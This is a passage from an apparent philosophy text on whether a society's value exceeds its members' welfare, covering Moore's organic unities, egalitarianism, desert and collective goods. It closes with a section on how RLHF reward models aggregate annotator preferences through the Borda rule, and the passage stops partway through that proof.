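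Unanimity can also fail because one person cares about fairness. If Tess prefers A to D on principle, although she is better off in D, the residents don't unanimously prefer D, so a Pareto principle about preferences doesn't rank the two states. Chang observes that the conflict never arises as long as someone always sides with fairness. But none of these limits affects a Pareto principle about welfare. It still ranks D higher because everyone in the town is better off in D, even if nobody has a false belief or a wish to interfere. To rank A higher, the judge must reject the Pareto principle about welfare.

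#### Accepting a jump in value

Giving up continuity helps only if unanimous gains have priority over the other value. If privacy instead has absolute priority over welfare, A ranks above D no matter how much everyone would gain in D, which makes the conflict with the Pareto principle much worse.

Giving priority to changes that benefit everyone makes sense when the competing value is a claim people hold against one another, because people can usually give up their claims. If the residents all knew the postmaster was opening their letters and agreed to let him continue in exchange for the benefits of D, most people would no longer think he was wronging them. In the original example he opens the letters secretly, so nobody has agreed. The judge must then decide whether giving the residents a benefit they would have accepted in exchange is as good as getting their consent.

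The same solution is much less natural when a society is better for containing something that benefits none of its members. Nobody has a right to it that they could waive, and it is hard to see why its value should disappear as soon as everyone would gain a penny without it. A judge who believes in such values does better to keep continuity and accept that some states are better even though everyone in them is slightly worse off. She can limit those losses by giving the values modest weight, but she can eliminate them only by giving the values no weight.

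## Can a whole be worth more or less than the sum of its parts?

Someone who thinks a society can be better without being better for anyone has to explain where the extra value comes from. One answer is that a society is a whole whose parts are people's lives, and that a whole can have value its parts lack. Moore gave this idea its standard form in *Principia Ethica*, though he was writing about value in general rather than societies.

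### Moore's principle

Intrinsic value is the value a thing has for its own sake, not as a means to something else. In "The Subject-Matter of Ethics", the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore claimed that the intrinsic value of a whole "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts". He called a whole "organic" if its value differs from that sum. He was certain that two good things can be worth far more together than they are separately, and that two bad things can be far worse together. He was less sure whether adding something bad could ever improve a whole, but thought it possible.

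His example is awareness of something beautiful. A beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little or no value. Awareness doesn't seem to have much value of its own either, since being aware of a kerbstone is worth almost nothing. Yet being aware of a beautiful object is very valuable. If the object and the awareness are each worth 1, the combination might be worth 20, which is 18 more than the sum of its parts.

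Moore distinguished the parts of such a whole from means, although the valuable thing can't exist without either. If the laws of nature were different, we might get the same result without the means, but no change in the laws could give us a whole without its part. A part also needn't share the value of the whole, just as neither stone in a pair is itself a pair.

To find out how much intrinsic value something has, Moore imagined it existing completely alone, so that its effects and surroundings wouldn't influence our judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes this "method of isolation" as asking whether a universe containing only that thing would be good. Taken literally, the test is impossible, because a pleasure can't exist without somebody who feels it. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*,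 follows the philosopher Noah Lemos in preferring a milder version, in which we think only about the pleasure.

### Two ways to reach the same total

Malicious pleasure is a common example of an organic unity. Suppose Tess is in pain, which has a value of −10, and Rosa takes pleasure in her pain. Rosa's pleasure would be worth 5 if she took it in something innocent. Adding these values gives −5, which implies that Rosa's enjoyment improves the situation. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, notes that anyone who just adds up the parts seems committed to this conclusion, though most people would say her enjoyment makes things worse.

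In *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, Hurka (1998) distinguishes two interpretations of Moore's principle. On the holistic interpretation, which was Moore's own, Rosa's pleasure keeps its value of 5, but the whole has an additional value, say −8. On the conditionality interpretation, defended by Christine Korsgaard, a part's value can change when it enters a whole. Rosa's pleasure is then itself worth −3, and the whole has no additional value.

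| | Tess's pain | Rosa's pleasure | Additional value of the whole | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | −10 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Holistic | −10 | 5 | −8 | −13 |
| Conditionality | −10 | −3 | 0 | −13 |

Hurka shows that the two interpretations can always give the same total, because one can assign to a part any value that the other assigns to the whole. Someone who only wants to rank states can therefore use either.

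They still disagree about what intrinsic value is. Moore thought it depends only on what a thing is like in itself, apart from its relations to anything else. Rosa's pleasure could be the same in itself if she were enjoying Tess's good fortune instead, so he had to give it the same value in both cases. On the other interpretation, intrinsic value can depend on relations. Kant, for example, held that happiness is good only in someone with a good will. In a later survey, *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) concludes that the choice between these definitions of "intrinsic" makes no substantive difference, since any claim made with one can also be made with the other.

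The interpretations do leave different things to explain. If the value of a part varies with its surroundings, we need to explain why Rosa's pleasure becomes bad, instead of Tess's pain becoming worse because Rosa enjoys it. Values of 5 and −18 would also add up to −13. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value*, Moore doesn't face this question because he places the badness in the combination. His isolation test also depends on his view, because if values vary with context, something good alone may not be good elsewhere.

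Some cases suit one interpretation better than the other. If Rosa's pleasure keeps its value of 5, the situation contains something to welcome, which is hard to believe. But suppose Sunil is pained by Tess's pain out of compassion. We would still want to relieve his pain, so it seems natural to say that it remains bad even if his compassion makes the whole better.

Dancy (2003) argues in *Are there organic unities?* that intrinsic value does vary with context, appealing to an essential link between values and reasons. For example, a painting might be worth 1 while it sits in an attic. If the town hangs it in the library and people look at it every day, they have much more reason to protect it. If our reasons to protect a thing come from its value, the painting's value should have risen too, but Moore has to say that it is still worth only 1.

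Moore could answer that people should protect the painting for the sake of a larger whole, their awareness of its beauty. *Two kinds of holism about values* defends him by comparing two claims. The first is that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, and the second is that a part has the same value everywhere. Together they imply an atomism that the paper treats as absurd, so one of them must be false. Moore rejects the first and Dancy the second. The paper argues that Moore's choice avoids positing unnecessary values and preserves a link between values and reasons that Dancy himself accepts. But both sides appeal to such a link, so it can't settle the dispute until we know which reasons come from a part and which from the whole.

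### Can values be added?

Moore's definition requires adding values, but he didn't say on what scale. Suppose two parts are worth 4 and 6, and the whole is worth 10. If the zero on the scale is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius, we can add 1 to every number without changing what the numbers mean. The parts are then worth 5 and 7, which add up to 12, but the whole is worth 11. Whether the whole is an organic unity would depend on where we put the zero. The definition makes sense only if value is like length, where two rods laid end to end are as long as the sum of their lengths.

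But if there are organic unities, value can't be like length. If one rod is longer than another, it stays longer when we extend both by the same amount. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave an example in which value doesn't work this way. Suppose looking at a painting is slightly better than listening to a piece of music. For someone who is also going to look at an almost identical painting, the music may be the better addition, because variety is good. If the values of the painting, the music and the second painting are *p*, *m* and *s*, the first judgement requires *p* > *m* and the second requires *m* + *s* > *p* + *s*. No numbers satisfy both, so if Chisholm is right about the example, Moore's definition relies on sums that don't exist.

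We can repair the definition by using the reversal itself. There is then an organic unity whenever combining each of two things with the same third thing changes their ranking. This requires only comparisons, so it works even if values have no sum.

Even if parts can change in value, it is not easy to treat the value of a whole as the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose Rosa and Sunil commit the same crime, and the town punishes only Rosa. Her punishment and her crime seem less bad together than her punishment and his crime. Both pairs contain the same punishment, so if values add up, the difference must come from the crimes. We would have to say Rosa's crime is now less bad than Sunil's because the town punished her for it. It is more natural to say the crimes are equally bad, and punishment is less bad when it falls on the person who committed the crime.

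### Do the examples depend on how we describe the parts?

Zimmerman doubts that the standard examples involve organic unities. In his version of malicious pleasure, John is pleased at Mary's pain. Chisholm and Lemos regard "John is pleased" as a good part of a bad whole. Zimmerman argues that this description leaves out too much for the state to have any value, since it fits innocent and malicious pleasures equally well. We may think it good because we imagine John being *just* pleased, with nothing inappropriate about his pleasure. That state might be good, but it isn't part of a malicious pleasure. On this view, the state that has value, John's being pleased at Mary's pain, is simply bad, so in Rosa's case there is no 5 to offset.

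The idea that some descriptions are too thin to assign a value to is plausible for other reasons. Suppose a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good, measures the value of a pleasure by multiplying its duration by its intensity. A pleasure with a duration of 10 and an intensity of 5 is worth 50, but we can't calculate a value from "John is pleased" because it gives neither duration nor intensity.

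Compassion is a harder case for Zimmerman. He grants, for the sake of argument, that Jane's pain at Mary's pain is bad while her compassion as a whole is good. He suggests that the whole has another part, which is that Jane feels an appropriate emotion. If her pain is worth −5 and the appropriateness is worth 7, her compassion is worth 2 by simple addition. The philosopher W. D. Ross had already objected that a relation between the parts of a whole can't count as another part. Zimmerman admits that he has no positive argument that the values balance this way, and he doesn't claim to have proved that organic unities don't exist. He concludes that Moore was too confident, and suspects that not much depends on the question, since both sides usually agree about how good the wholes are.

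Redescription defends addition too easily if we can count any relation as a part and give it whatever value we need. Splitting outcomes protected Harsanyi's axioms in the same way. A new part should have a value that we would recognise in other cases. *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka, 2019) contains an example that meets this standard. The philosopher Derek Parfit had suggested that pleasure and goods such as knowledge may have little or no value for a person separately, but be valuable together. Hurka points out that someone who reads poetry while enjoying a chocolate has both pleasure and a worthwhile activity, but not the combination Parfit had in mind. The pleasure has to be pleasure in the poetry, so that it fits its object. Fitting attitudes also seem good in other cases, such as when someone feels ashamed of a malicious desire. If the parts are the reading and a fitting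 pleasure in it, the whole may be worth no more than their sum.

### Nozick's theory of value

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick used "organic unity" differently from Moore, to mean the degree to which a thing unifies diverse material, and proposed that this degree is the thing's intrinsic value. Moore's principle covers how the value of a whole relates to the values of its parts, but not what makes anything valuable.

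Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) explains that Nozick's evidence is how people already rank things. They admire paintings that bring varied forms and colours together more than monotonous ones. They rate Newton's theory above Kepler's because it explains a wider range of facts, and they value human beings more than worms, which are less complex. Nozick thought that unified diversity best explained all these rankings. He accepted that other things, such as pleasure, might also be valuable, and that unity could take a different form in each field.

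Nozick gave little evidence for his theory. He cited writers who supported his claims about art, science and biology, but he didn't survey these fields or respond to contrary views. The theory also seems to imply that some human lives are worth more than others, because people differ in how much diversity their lives unify.

The theory is also vague. Wang (2007), in *A Philosophical Investigation of the Myth of Organic Unity*, reports Hailwood's objection that Nozick didn't explain in enough detail how unity and diversity are related. A village with one faith and two trades may be tightly unified, while a port with a dozen faiths is diverse but loosely connected, and we can't tell from the theory which has more value. The theory may also rate some societies too highly. A dictatorship that directs people of every region and profession towards a single war unifies a very diverse population,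 and Nozick's defenders would have to explain why this isn't the right kind of unity.

Wang answers the charge that Nozick's theory is vague by fitting it into utilitarian frameworks. In one of them, parents should take their children to museums, which offer more organic unity than video games, but only to the extent that this satisfies people's preferences. This gives the theory a practical use, but unity becomes only a means to satisfying preferences, whereas Nozick proposed it as a source of intrinsic value.

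### When the parts are people's lives

Suppose the whole is the town, the parts are its residents' lives, and the value of each life is the resident's welfare. Two judges think the town's value can differ from its total welfare. The first subtracts from that total a quarter of the gap between the best-off and worst-off residents. The second subtracts 1 for each resident whose letters someone secretly opens.

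| | A: (6, 6, 6) | B: (10, 7, 2) | C: (6, 6, 6), letters opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| First judge | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| Second judge | 18 | 19 | 17 |

Either of Hurka's interpretations fits the first judge. She can say that the lives in B are worth 19 together and that the gap of 8 makes the whole worse by 2, for a total of 17. Or she can say that each unit of welfare counts for 0.75 if it goes to the best-off resident and 1.25 if it goes to the worst-off, so the lives contribute 7.5, 7 and 2.5, which also total 17.

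Her rule therefore weights people by rank and violates separability, so the welfare of unaffected people can change which of two options is better. This is the kind of reversal that defines an organic unity. But she is still a welfarist, since she needs only the residents' welfare numbers. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem does not count against her rule, because the rule gives every resident's welfare a positive weight.

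The second judge ranks A above C, so she is not a welfarist, but she doesn't need to believe in organic unities. She can say that the opened letters reduce the value the victim's life adds to the world without making that life worse for the victim. The value of the town is then the sum of what each life contributes. Zimmerman makes the same distinction when he says that malicious pleasure may make the world worse while making the person who feels it better off. Moore and his contemporaries had no separate concept of what is good for a person. They treated a person's good as whatever is good and located in that person's life.

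Value outside anyone's life doesn't require organic unities either. Moore thought that a beautiful world of mountains, rivers and sunsets would be good even if no one ever experienced it. Someone who adds the value of this beauty to the value of people's welfare rejects welfarism but still treats total value as a sum. So whether a society has value beyond its members' welfare is a separate question from whether it is worth more than the sum of its parts.

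Moore's original definition can obscure this by counting too many cases as organic. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's welfare gives A a value of about 7.35, although its total welfare is 18. If the value of each part is its welfare, A counts as an organic unity. But the prioritarian's ranking is separable, so there is no reversal. She thinks that what a life adds to the town's value isn't proportional to how well that life goes for the person living it.

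Many arguments for "holism" about society support only the first judge. Suppose someone says that we can't tell how good a town is by looking at its residents one at a time, because we also have to see who is rich and who is poor. The first judge can agree and remain a welfarist. So finding it plausible that a society is more than a collection of individuals is not by itself a reason to reject welfarism.

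Arguments from people's dependence on one another establish even less. People depend on one another for work, language and company, and may owe much of their identity to their society. Moore noted that followers of Hegel called wholes organic when their parts depended on one another, as the organs of a body do, and replied that such dependence implies nothing about value. If Sunil's closest friend, Tess, moves away, his welfare falls, and a utilitarian who adds up individual welfare will count that loss.

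A utilitarian can also accept organic unities within a single life. Some philosophers think that a life whose days get better is better than one whose days get worse, even if the daily totals are the same. Heathwood mentions the reply that an upward trajectory may be valuable only for its effects. Even if the trajectory matters in itself, it does so by affecting how well the life goes for the person living it. A life with days worth 2, 4 and 6 might have a welfare of 13, and one with days worth 6, 4 and 2 a welfare of 11. A utilitarian can accept both figures and add them up.

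An argument against welfarism needs a case where a state is worse although nobody in it is worse off, and malicious pleasure could be such a case. If Rosa's enjoyment of Tess's pain makes Rosa better off and harms nobody, any welfarist view that accepts strong Pareto implies that the enjoyment makes the town better, but someone who values the enjoyment at −3 thinks it makes the town worse.

A welfarist could reply that this kind of pleasure doesn't benefit Rosa. But if it leaves her welfare unchanged, the town is equally good with or without her enjoyment. To agree that her enjoyment makes the town worse, the welfarist must hold that it makes Rosa's life worse for her. Nozick came close to saying this when he wrote that an immoral person's conduct leaves him with "a less valuable existence", even if he doesn't feel or care about the loss. But a less valuable life may not be worse for the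 person living it, and the welfarist has to show that it is.

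## Which features of a society might matter beyond the welfare of its members?

Rosa's pleasure in Tess's pain is part of Rosa's life, so a welfarist can argue that it makes her life worse. It is harder to argue that a feature of a society as a whole makes anyone's life worse. We can test whether such a feature matters in itself by holding every resident's welfare fixed, changing the feature, and asking whether the town is better or worse. We did this for the opened letters when we compared A with C.

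Individualists, who think that only people's lives have value in themselves, can object in two ways. They can deny that the feature could change while everyone's welfare stayed the same, because the feature is part of living well. Or they can accept that this is possible but distrust our reaction to the comparison. The feature usually affects welfare in real life, so we may be responding to effects we were told to ignore, or we may just have a taste for societies of that kind.

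### Equality

The test cannot be run on the size of welfare gaps, because if Rosa has 10, Sunil 7 and Tess 2, nobody can change the gaps and keep the numbers. A judge who marks B down for its gaps can therefore still be a welfarist. But the reason for a gap can vary while welfare stays fixed, and many egalitarians care about that reason. The philosopher Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, objects to inequality only when some people are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, which he considers unfair. Suppose Tess has 2 in one town because of an illness she has had since birth, and 2 in another because she gambled away her savings knowing the odds. On Temkin's view, the first town is worse in one respect.

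Hausman (2014) doubts that the word "unfair" explains much here. In his example, two people enjoy a day's hiking, and the happier one is lucky enough to glimpse an eagle. If equality has value in itself, it would have been better if the other hiker had seen it, whatever the effect on total welfare. But if "comparatively unfair" just means "unequal", calling the outcome unfair doesn't explain why that would have been better. Temkin's mention of fault and choice helps show which inequalities are bad, but it doesn't fully answer Hausman's question.

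The best-known objection is Parfit's Levelling Down Objection, from *Equality and Priority* (1997). Suppose a disaster reduces everyone in B to a welfare of 2. This removes the inequality but benefits nobody. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that the disaster is good in one respect, and that blinding the sighted would be too, even if it did nothing for the blind. Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive.

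Temkin accepts the implication. He thinks a world in which only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world in which everyone is, but he doesn't think we should blind anyone, because equality isn't all that matters. The judge who subtracts a quarter of the gap from total welfare also rejects levelling down, since she scores B at 17 and the levelled-down town at 6. Raising one resident's welfare by *d* can widen the gap by at most *d*, so it always raises her score. If she subtracted twice the gap, she would score (6, 6, 6) at 18 and (7, 7, 11) at 17, and so prefer the state in which everyone is worse off. In Parfit's terms, she would then be a Strong Egalitarian rather than a Moderate.

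Parfit (2012) later argued that Moderates can't answer the objection by pointing to their overall verdicts, because we should also reject a theory that makes implausible claims about which facts can make outcomes better or worse. This seems right, since a theory that counted red front doors as slightly good would be mistaken even if the doors never changed its ranking of outcomes. The egalitarian therefore has to defend the claim that levelling down does some good.

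According to Temkin, people deny this because they accept what he calls the Slogan, the claim that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect. He tests it on a case of Parfit's. A generation can use up its resources and have children now, or save resources and have children a few years later. Different children would be born in each case. The children born under the first policy have less good lives than the later children would have had, but they would not otherwise have existed, so the policy is worse for nobody. Almost everyone still thinks it is the worse policy. The case is strong evidence against the Slogan but not against welfarism, since a welfarist can compare how well off the two sets of children would be even if the policy makes nobody worse off.

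The best individualist reply is Broome's claim in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that injustice is bad for the person who suffers it. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that, on his theory, fairness requires treating equal claims equally, so whether Tess has been treated fairly depends on how others have been treated. If unfairness is part of what makes Tess badly off, bringing the others down to her level does her some good, and the Slogan no longer counts against equality. Broome's claim also explains why inequality seems to give a particular person a complaint.

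The claim that having less than others makes a person's life go worse is less convincing when the people concerned know nothing of one another. In Parfit's Divided World, half of humanity has a welfare of 100 and the other half 200, and neither half knows that the other exists because no one has crossed the ocean between them. It is hard to believe that the better-off half makes anyone's life go worse. An egalitarian can still say that everyone having 145 would be better, but so can a prioritarian whose function curves sharply enough. The product rule ranks 145 for everyone higher, because 145 × 145 = 21,025 and 100 × 200 = 20,000, though the sum of square roots ranks the unequal state slightly higher. Parfit compares the prioritarian's concern for the worse off to the difficulty of breathing at high altitude, which would be just as great if nobody lived lower down. So the Divided World gives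 little support to equality as such.

Broome denies that the Levelling Down Objection favours prioritarians. In *Lessons from economics* he points out that their formulas can also be written as total welfare minus a penalty for inequality. The square-root formula, which rates B as equal to everyone having 5.8, in effect subtracts about 1.6 from B's total of 19. Levelling B down to (2, 2, 2) removes that penalty. By contrast, a rule that multiplies the welfare levels of each pair of residents and adds the results isn't separable, but levelling down raises none of its terms. Under this rule, A scores 108, B scores 104 and the levelled-down town scores 12.

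This shows that we can't infer a judge's reasons from her formula. Someone can rank A above B without thinking that levelling down is good in any way. But this point doesn't help Temkin. His reason is that undeserved inequality is unfair, and levelling down does remove that unfairness.

### Desert

Ross held that four things are good in themselves: virtue, pleasure, knowledge and the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous. To support the last, he asked readers of *The Right and the Good* (1930) to imagine two worlds with the same amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the other the virtuous are miserable and the vicious are happy. He thought very few people would hesitate to call the first world better.

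Ross held the totals fixed but changed who was happy. We can make the test stricter by keeping B's numbers and changing the residents' characters. In one version of the town, Rosa, whose welfare is 10, is generous, and Tess, whose welfare is 2, is cruel. In the other, their characters are swapped. Each person has the same welfare in both versions, and the total amounts of generosity and cruelty are also the same. Anyone who thinks the second version is worse is judging it by something besides welfare.

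An individualist can't explain this by saying that virtue is good for the virtuous person, because the welfare numbers already include that benefit. A more promising explanation is that we value desert for its effects. Rewarding good conduct encourages it, and people enjoy seeing wrongdoers get what they deserve. Temkin removes these effects by comparing afterlives. The saints and sinners have finished their earthly lives, so there is nobody left to encourage or deter, and they live in separate heavens. He still thinks it worse if the sinners fare better than the saints. The individualist can reply that our reactions come from ordinary life and may be unreliable about heaven, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that the reaction is mistaken.

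Broome agreed that the sinners' good fortune may make things worse, but said this was because it wrongs the saints and so harms them. Temkin answers that the saints may know nothing about the sinners or, being saints, may know and be glad for them. He also changes the example so that the saints' circumstances improve enough to offset the harm the injustice does them. Overall, the saints are then no worse off than before, while the sinners are better off than before and still better off than the saints. Broome's principles imply that this is an improvement, which Temkin denies.

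Broome and Temkin also disagree about a world containing only sinners, who all live as well as saints deserve to. Broome sees no injustice in it, because he thinks desert determines only how people should fare relative to one another. Temkin replies that, on this view, a world where everyone has a wretched life is as just as one where everyone has a wonderful life, as long as decent people stay proportionately better off. A purely relative standard also doesn't explain the belief that a punishment can be too harsh for the crime, whatever happens to other offenders.

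Temkin seems right about how most people understand desert, but the absolute standard has an uncomfortable consequence. If sinners fare better than they deserve, making them suffer is an improvement in one respect even if it helps nobody. Moore accepted something close to this. Heathwood explains that, for Moore, a wrongdoer's past wickedness and his suffering under punishment can form a whole that is less bad than the wickedness alone. Anyone appalled by blinding the sighted for the sake of equality needs to explain why hurting the guilty for no one's benefit is different. One answer is that the guilty have forfeited a claim to do well, but this explains only why hurting them might not wrong them, not why their suffering would be good. A more cautious view is that it is better for happiness to go to the virtuous, but that misery is never good in any respect.

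### Language and culture

Some goods are collective only because nobody can supply them alone. A dam protects a whole town, but it does so by keeping each household's home dry. The philosopher Charles Taylor called such goods convergent and contrasted them with irreducibly social goods. *Irreducibly Social Goods as a Presupposition for the Defense of Collective Right* describes irreducibly social goods as those that a group shares or understands against a common background, so that we can't break them down into goods for individuals.

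Taylor's main examples are language and culture. Something other than a dam might have kept houses dry, but there would be no weddings or jokes without the shared practices that give their words and gestures meaning. We therefore can't describe these benefits without reference to the culture and then treat it as a tool for producing them. Taylor concludes that if we value such things, we must also value the culture that makes them possible, and not just as a means. He says something similar about relations of equality and frankness, which exist only between people who understand themselves to be on those terms.

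This is a good argument against treating culture as a dam, but it doesn't show that a culture has any value beyond its value for people. Suppose each of the three residents gains 2 units of welfare from a language they all speak, and would gain nothing from a language that only one person spoke. The language is then worth 6 units to the town. We can't say how much of this Rosa produced, because her words are useless without listeners, but we can say that she receives 2 units. The residents can produce the value only together, yet all of it consists of benefits to individual residents. The individualist can therefore accept nearly everything Taylor says and add that a shared culture is part of each person's good life.

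To separate the two views, suppose the residents gradually give up the town's old language for one spoken across the country. They lose songs and jokes but gain books and jobs, and each of them ends up exactly as well off as before. If the town is now worse, it is worse even though no resident is worse off. Taylor's argument gives no reason to think the town is worse, because it concerns how benefits depend on a culture, and here each resident's overall benefit is the same.

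Residents may still have wanted the old language to survive, but an example of Parfit's, cited by Temkin, suggests that its loss need not harm them. You meet a stranger with a serious illness, hope that he recovers, and forget about him. When he recovers years later, your wish comes true, but your life goes no better. Temkin adds the case of Jean, who strongly wants certain graves to be well tended and weakly wants some sun-tan oil. If Liz can fulfil either wish with equal ease, most people think it better that she see to the graves, although only the oil would benefit Jean.

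If that is right, what people want for their town can affect how good the town is even when getting what they want doesn't make them better off. This departs only slightly from welfarism, since the old language would matter only because people cared about it. A judge who thinks the language would matter even if nobody cared about it has to value it the way Moore valued mountains no one ever sees.

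### Institutions and relations between people

Parfit set aside political equality and equality before the law, but he thought the demand for equality was most plausible in these two cases. One reason may be that influence is hard to level down. If Rosa has three votes and Sunil and Tess have one each, she has 60 per cent of the votes and can outvote the other two together. If she loses two votes, each of the three has a third of the total, so Sunil and Tess gain the influence that she loses.

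Three cases put institutions to the test:

- Rosa has three votes, but has only ever used them for measures that Sunil and Tess would have chosen anyway.
- A kind magistrate has the power to jail anyone he likes, but never uses it. On Pettit's view, the residents are unfree because they depend on his goodwill.
- A clerk burns the ballots unopened and announces the result they would have given.

In each case everyone is as well off as they would be under better institutions, yet many people would think that something is wrong.

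The individualist can explain much of this by appealing to risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the magistrate will turn cruel and cost each resident 5 units of welfare. Each resident then faces an expected loss of 0.05, even if he stays kind. The test therefore has to hold people's prospects fixed as well as their actual welfare. Once it does, much of the worry about Rosa's votes and the clerk's habits disappears. But for Pettit, even certain kindness isn't enough, because the residents still depend on it, while a law that binds the magistrate gives them a different standing.

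We can naturally count a person's standing as an equal as part of their welfare. Temkin notes that some people think freedom makes a life go better regardless of how it affects the way the life feels. Domination also has identifiable victims, so saying that it harms someone is less artificial than saying the same of a language that disappears without loss to anybody. But an individualist who includes standing in welfare can't measure how well off people are until they have decided what standing people ought to have, so welfare measurements are no longer neutral evidence about which institutions are just.

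The burnt ballots are different because the complaint is about what the clerk did. Parfit's Deontic Egalitarians think injustice lies strictly in how someone produced a state, not in the state itself. They avoid the Levelling Down Objection, but they cannot object to the inequality in the Divided World, because it involves no wrongdoing. A judge who includes a state's history in its description can count the clerk's conduct against the town, as she could other violations of rights.

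Her case is strongest where justice is purely procedural. If two people have equal claims to one place in a clinic, fairness may require a lottery, and no standard apart from the draw determines who should win. Someone who rigs the lottery therefore can't defend himself, as the clerk can, by saying that the result was at least correct.

### Does everything good contribute to human life?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that whatever is good or bad is so ultimately because of what it contributes, or could contribute, to human life and its quality. This humanistic principle rules out value in Moore's unseen mountains, in a nation's glory apart from what it does for people, and in a culture that could no longer enrich anyone's life. It also seems to rule out any good in levelling down, since that improves nobody's life.

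The principle doesn't exclude collective goods. Raz thought that some of them, such as a tolerant society, are good in themselves, and he rejected the narrower view that only the states of individuals, or aspects of their lives, can be good in themselves. A tolerant society can contribute to people's lives by being part of how they live, as well as through its effects. The quality of a life can also mean more than how well it goes for the person living it. A cruel man's life may be worse in quality than a kind man's even if both have the same welfare.

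Raz's principle is also weaker than the one Blackorby and colleagues use to defend Pareto indifference, on which a state can be better only if somebody in it is better off. Raz's principle concerns why things have value, and it doesn't require every difference in value between two states to match a difference in somebody's welfare. A person who thinks C worse than A could say that privacy matters because of what it contributes to human life in general, and that opening letters is therefore bad even when it makes nobody worse off. The individualist will ask why the value should remain when the contribution is missing, which is Smart's complaint about rule worship. Accepting Raz's principle doesn't settle this, because we still have to decide whether it applies to privacy as a practice or to each opened letter.

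### Sacrificing people to the whole

Valuing a society as a whole also faces a political objection. Organic theories compare society to a living body. A surgeon may remove a foot to save a patient, and the foot has no life of its own to lose. If citizens are like limbs, a ruler may sacrifice some of them for the health of the whole. *The Doctrine of Fascism*, published under Mussolini's name in 1932, described the state as absolute and individuals as relative to it.

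According to *Social Organization*, such theories go wrong when people imagine society as a super-person of whom individuals are dependent parts, and who may therefore speak for them. It is harmless to say only that a society, like an army, is a whole with characteristics its members lack. A super-person can speak only through an actual human being. Anyone who feels inspired can claim that role, so the claims conflict, and under the theory the role goes to the ruler. He obtains agreement by force, and people's obedience is then redescribed as submission to their own "real" will. The chapter identifies three fictions: that a greater being with a will exists, that the ruler's acts express its will, and that forced obedience is agreement.

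In Nozick's version of the objection, imposing costs on some members of a society for the overall good is unlike accepting pain at the dentist's for a greater benefit later. He argued that there is no social entity with a good of its own that undergoes the sacrifice. There are only different people, and a person who bears a cost for the others' benefit is not compensated for it.

This objection applies to utilitarians as much as to organic theorists. In the move from A to B, Tess loses 4 units so that Rosa and Sunil can gain 5 between them. Martin (1991), in *Order Theoretic Properties of Holistic Ethical Theories*, counts utilitarianism as a paradigm of holism, which he defines as basing a theory's key moral idea on a property of the group that arises from relations among its members. So someone who adds up welfare can't use Nozick's remark against equality or a shared culture without also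 giving up adding welfare.

Defenders of these values can also reply that someone can value a feature of a society without believing that the society is itself a person. Equality is a relation between Rosa, Sunil and Tess, and it has no interests and can't suffer. Temkin agrees that "societies aren't the proper objects of moral concern, individuals in societies are", and still thinks that justice and equality help to make outcomes good. Some claims about groups do go further. Martin describes an argument in environmental ethics that exterminating a species such as the snail darter is wrong because the species itself has a right to exist, apart from any harm to its members or to humans. A similar right for nations would compete with the rights of their citizens, but valuing equality, desert or freedom from domination doesn't commit anyone to such a right.

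This reply removes the need for fictions such as a social person, but residents can still end up worse off. A judge who values the old language for its own sake will sometimes favour keeping it even when every resident would gain from giving it up. She can still accept constraints that forbid forcing anyone to speak it, however she ranks the results.

A more practical worry is who gets to say what these values require. According to *Social Organization*, if I claim to express your interest, you have the authority to say whether it is really yours. Tess can object when an official misjudges her welfare, and she can complain about being dominated or decide to waive her claim. She has no such authority over a value that isn't a value for anyone. If an official says that the town's greatness or unity requires a sacrifice, the residents can argue with him, but they can't correct him by reporting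 how their own lives are going. So we have reason to be more suspicious of appeals to national unity than of appeals to fair treatment or freedom from domination.

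## What do present AI systems aggregate?

Companies that build AI systems also have to combine the wishes of people who disagree. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text. Its developers then use people's judgements of its answers to make it more helpful and less likely to write harmful text. People judge the same answers differently, so this training must aggregate their judgements by some rule, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

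### How human feedback becomes a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three stages:

1. People called annotators see a prompt and two answers, and say which answer they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, to the annotators' choices.
3. They train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

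The second stage usually uses the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*(*y*) is the score of answer *y*, the chance that a person prefers *y* to *z* is σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal scores give a chance of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Developers look for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable.

This formula treats annotators as interchangeable. It assumes that they share one scale and that any disagreement between them is due to chance. This is reasonable when they are judging which of two answers gets a sum right. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that people also disagree because they have different values, in which case there is no shared scale to recover. Fitting a single score to their choices is a form of preference aggregation.

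### Borda's rule inside the reward model

In an idealised case, the rule is the Borda rule. Let *P*(*y*, *z*) be the share of annotators who prefer *y* to *z*. The Borda score of *y* is the average of *P*(*y*, *z*) over the candidate answers *z*, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers *y* to a random rival. The theorem states that the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda score if developers know *P* for every pair and the reward model can give each answer any score without affecting the others.

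The proof has four steps:

- Fitting minimises a loss, the average of −*P*(*y*, *z*) log σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) over all pairs.
- At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each *r*(*y*) is zero. This gives Borda(*y*) = the average over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), so the model predicts correctly how often *y* wins overall.
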